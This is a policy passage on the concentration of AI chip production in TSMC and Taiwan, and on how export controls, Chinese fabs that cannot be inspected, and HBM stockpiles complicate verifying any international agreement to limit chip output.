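Concentration also gives a few companies and governments power over everyone else. TSMC decides whose orders to fill first, and in November Washington changed the terms on which five countries could buy chips without consulting those countries. An international agreement could increase this power. A limit on production would work much like a cartel's quota, raising prices and protecting the companies that already have capacity. Countries without chips might see the agreement as a way to keep them from ever getting any. They would have more reason to join if it guaranteed them a share of the permitted output.

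New factories outside Taiwan make the supply safer but give inspectors more places to watch. The extra inspection is manageable when the new factory belongs to a company that already reports its production. TSMC plans fewer than 20 sites in Taiwan and abroad, while the IAEA oversees more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A second independent supplier, such as Intel, would reduce both TSMC's power and the risk of depending on Taiwan, but would add another set of records to check.

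Factories that outsiders cannot inspect are a much greater problem, and export controls have encouraged China to build them. The Decoder reports that Huawei is expanding its own plants, which could eventually rival SMIC's. China's supply chain is also concentrated, so inspectors could count its chips in the same way, but only if the Chinese government let them in. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help a future agreement by keeping most chips in a few countries. But the controls also make an agreement harder by encouraging Chinese production that other governments cannot see or stop.

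Stockpiles create a similar conflict. A company that keeps six months' supply of HBM can survive a blockade, but those stacks could also go into chips that no registry lists. China's 13 million stacks, bought legally in South Korea before the rules changed, kept Huawei's production going for two years.
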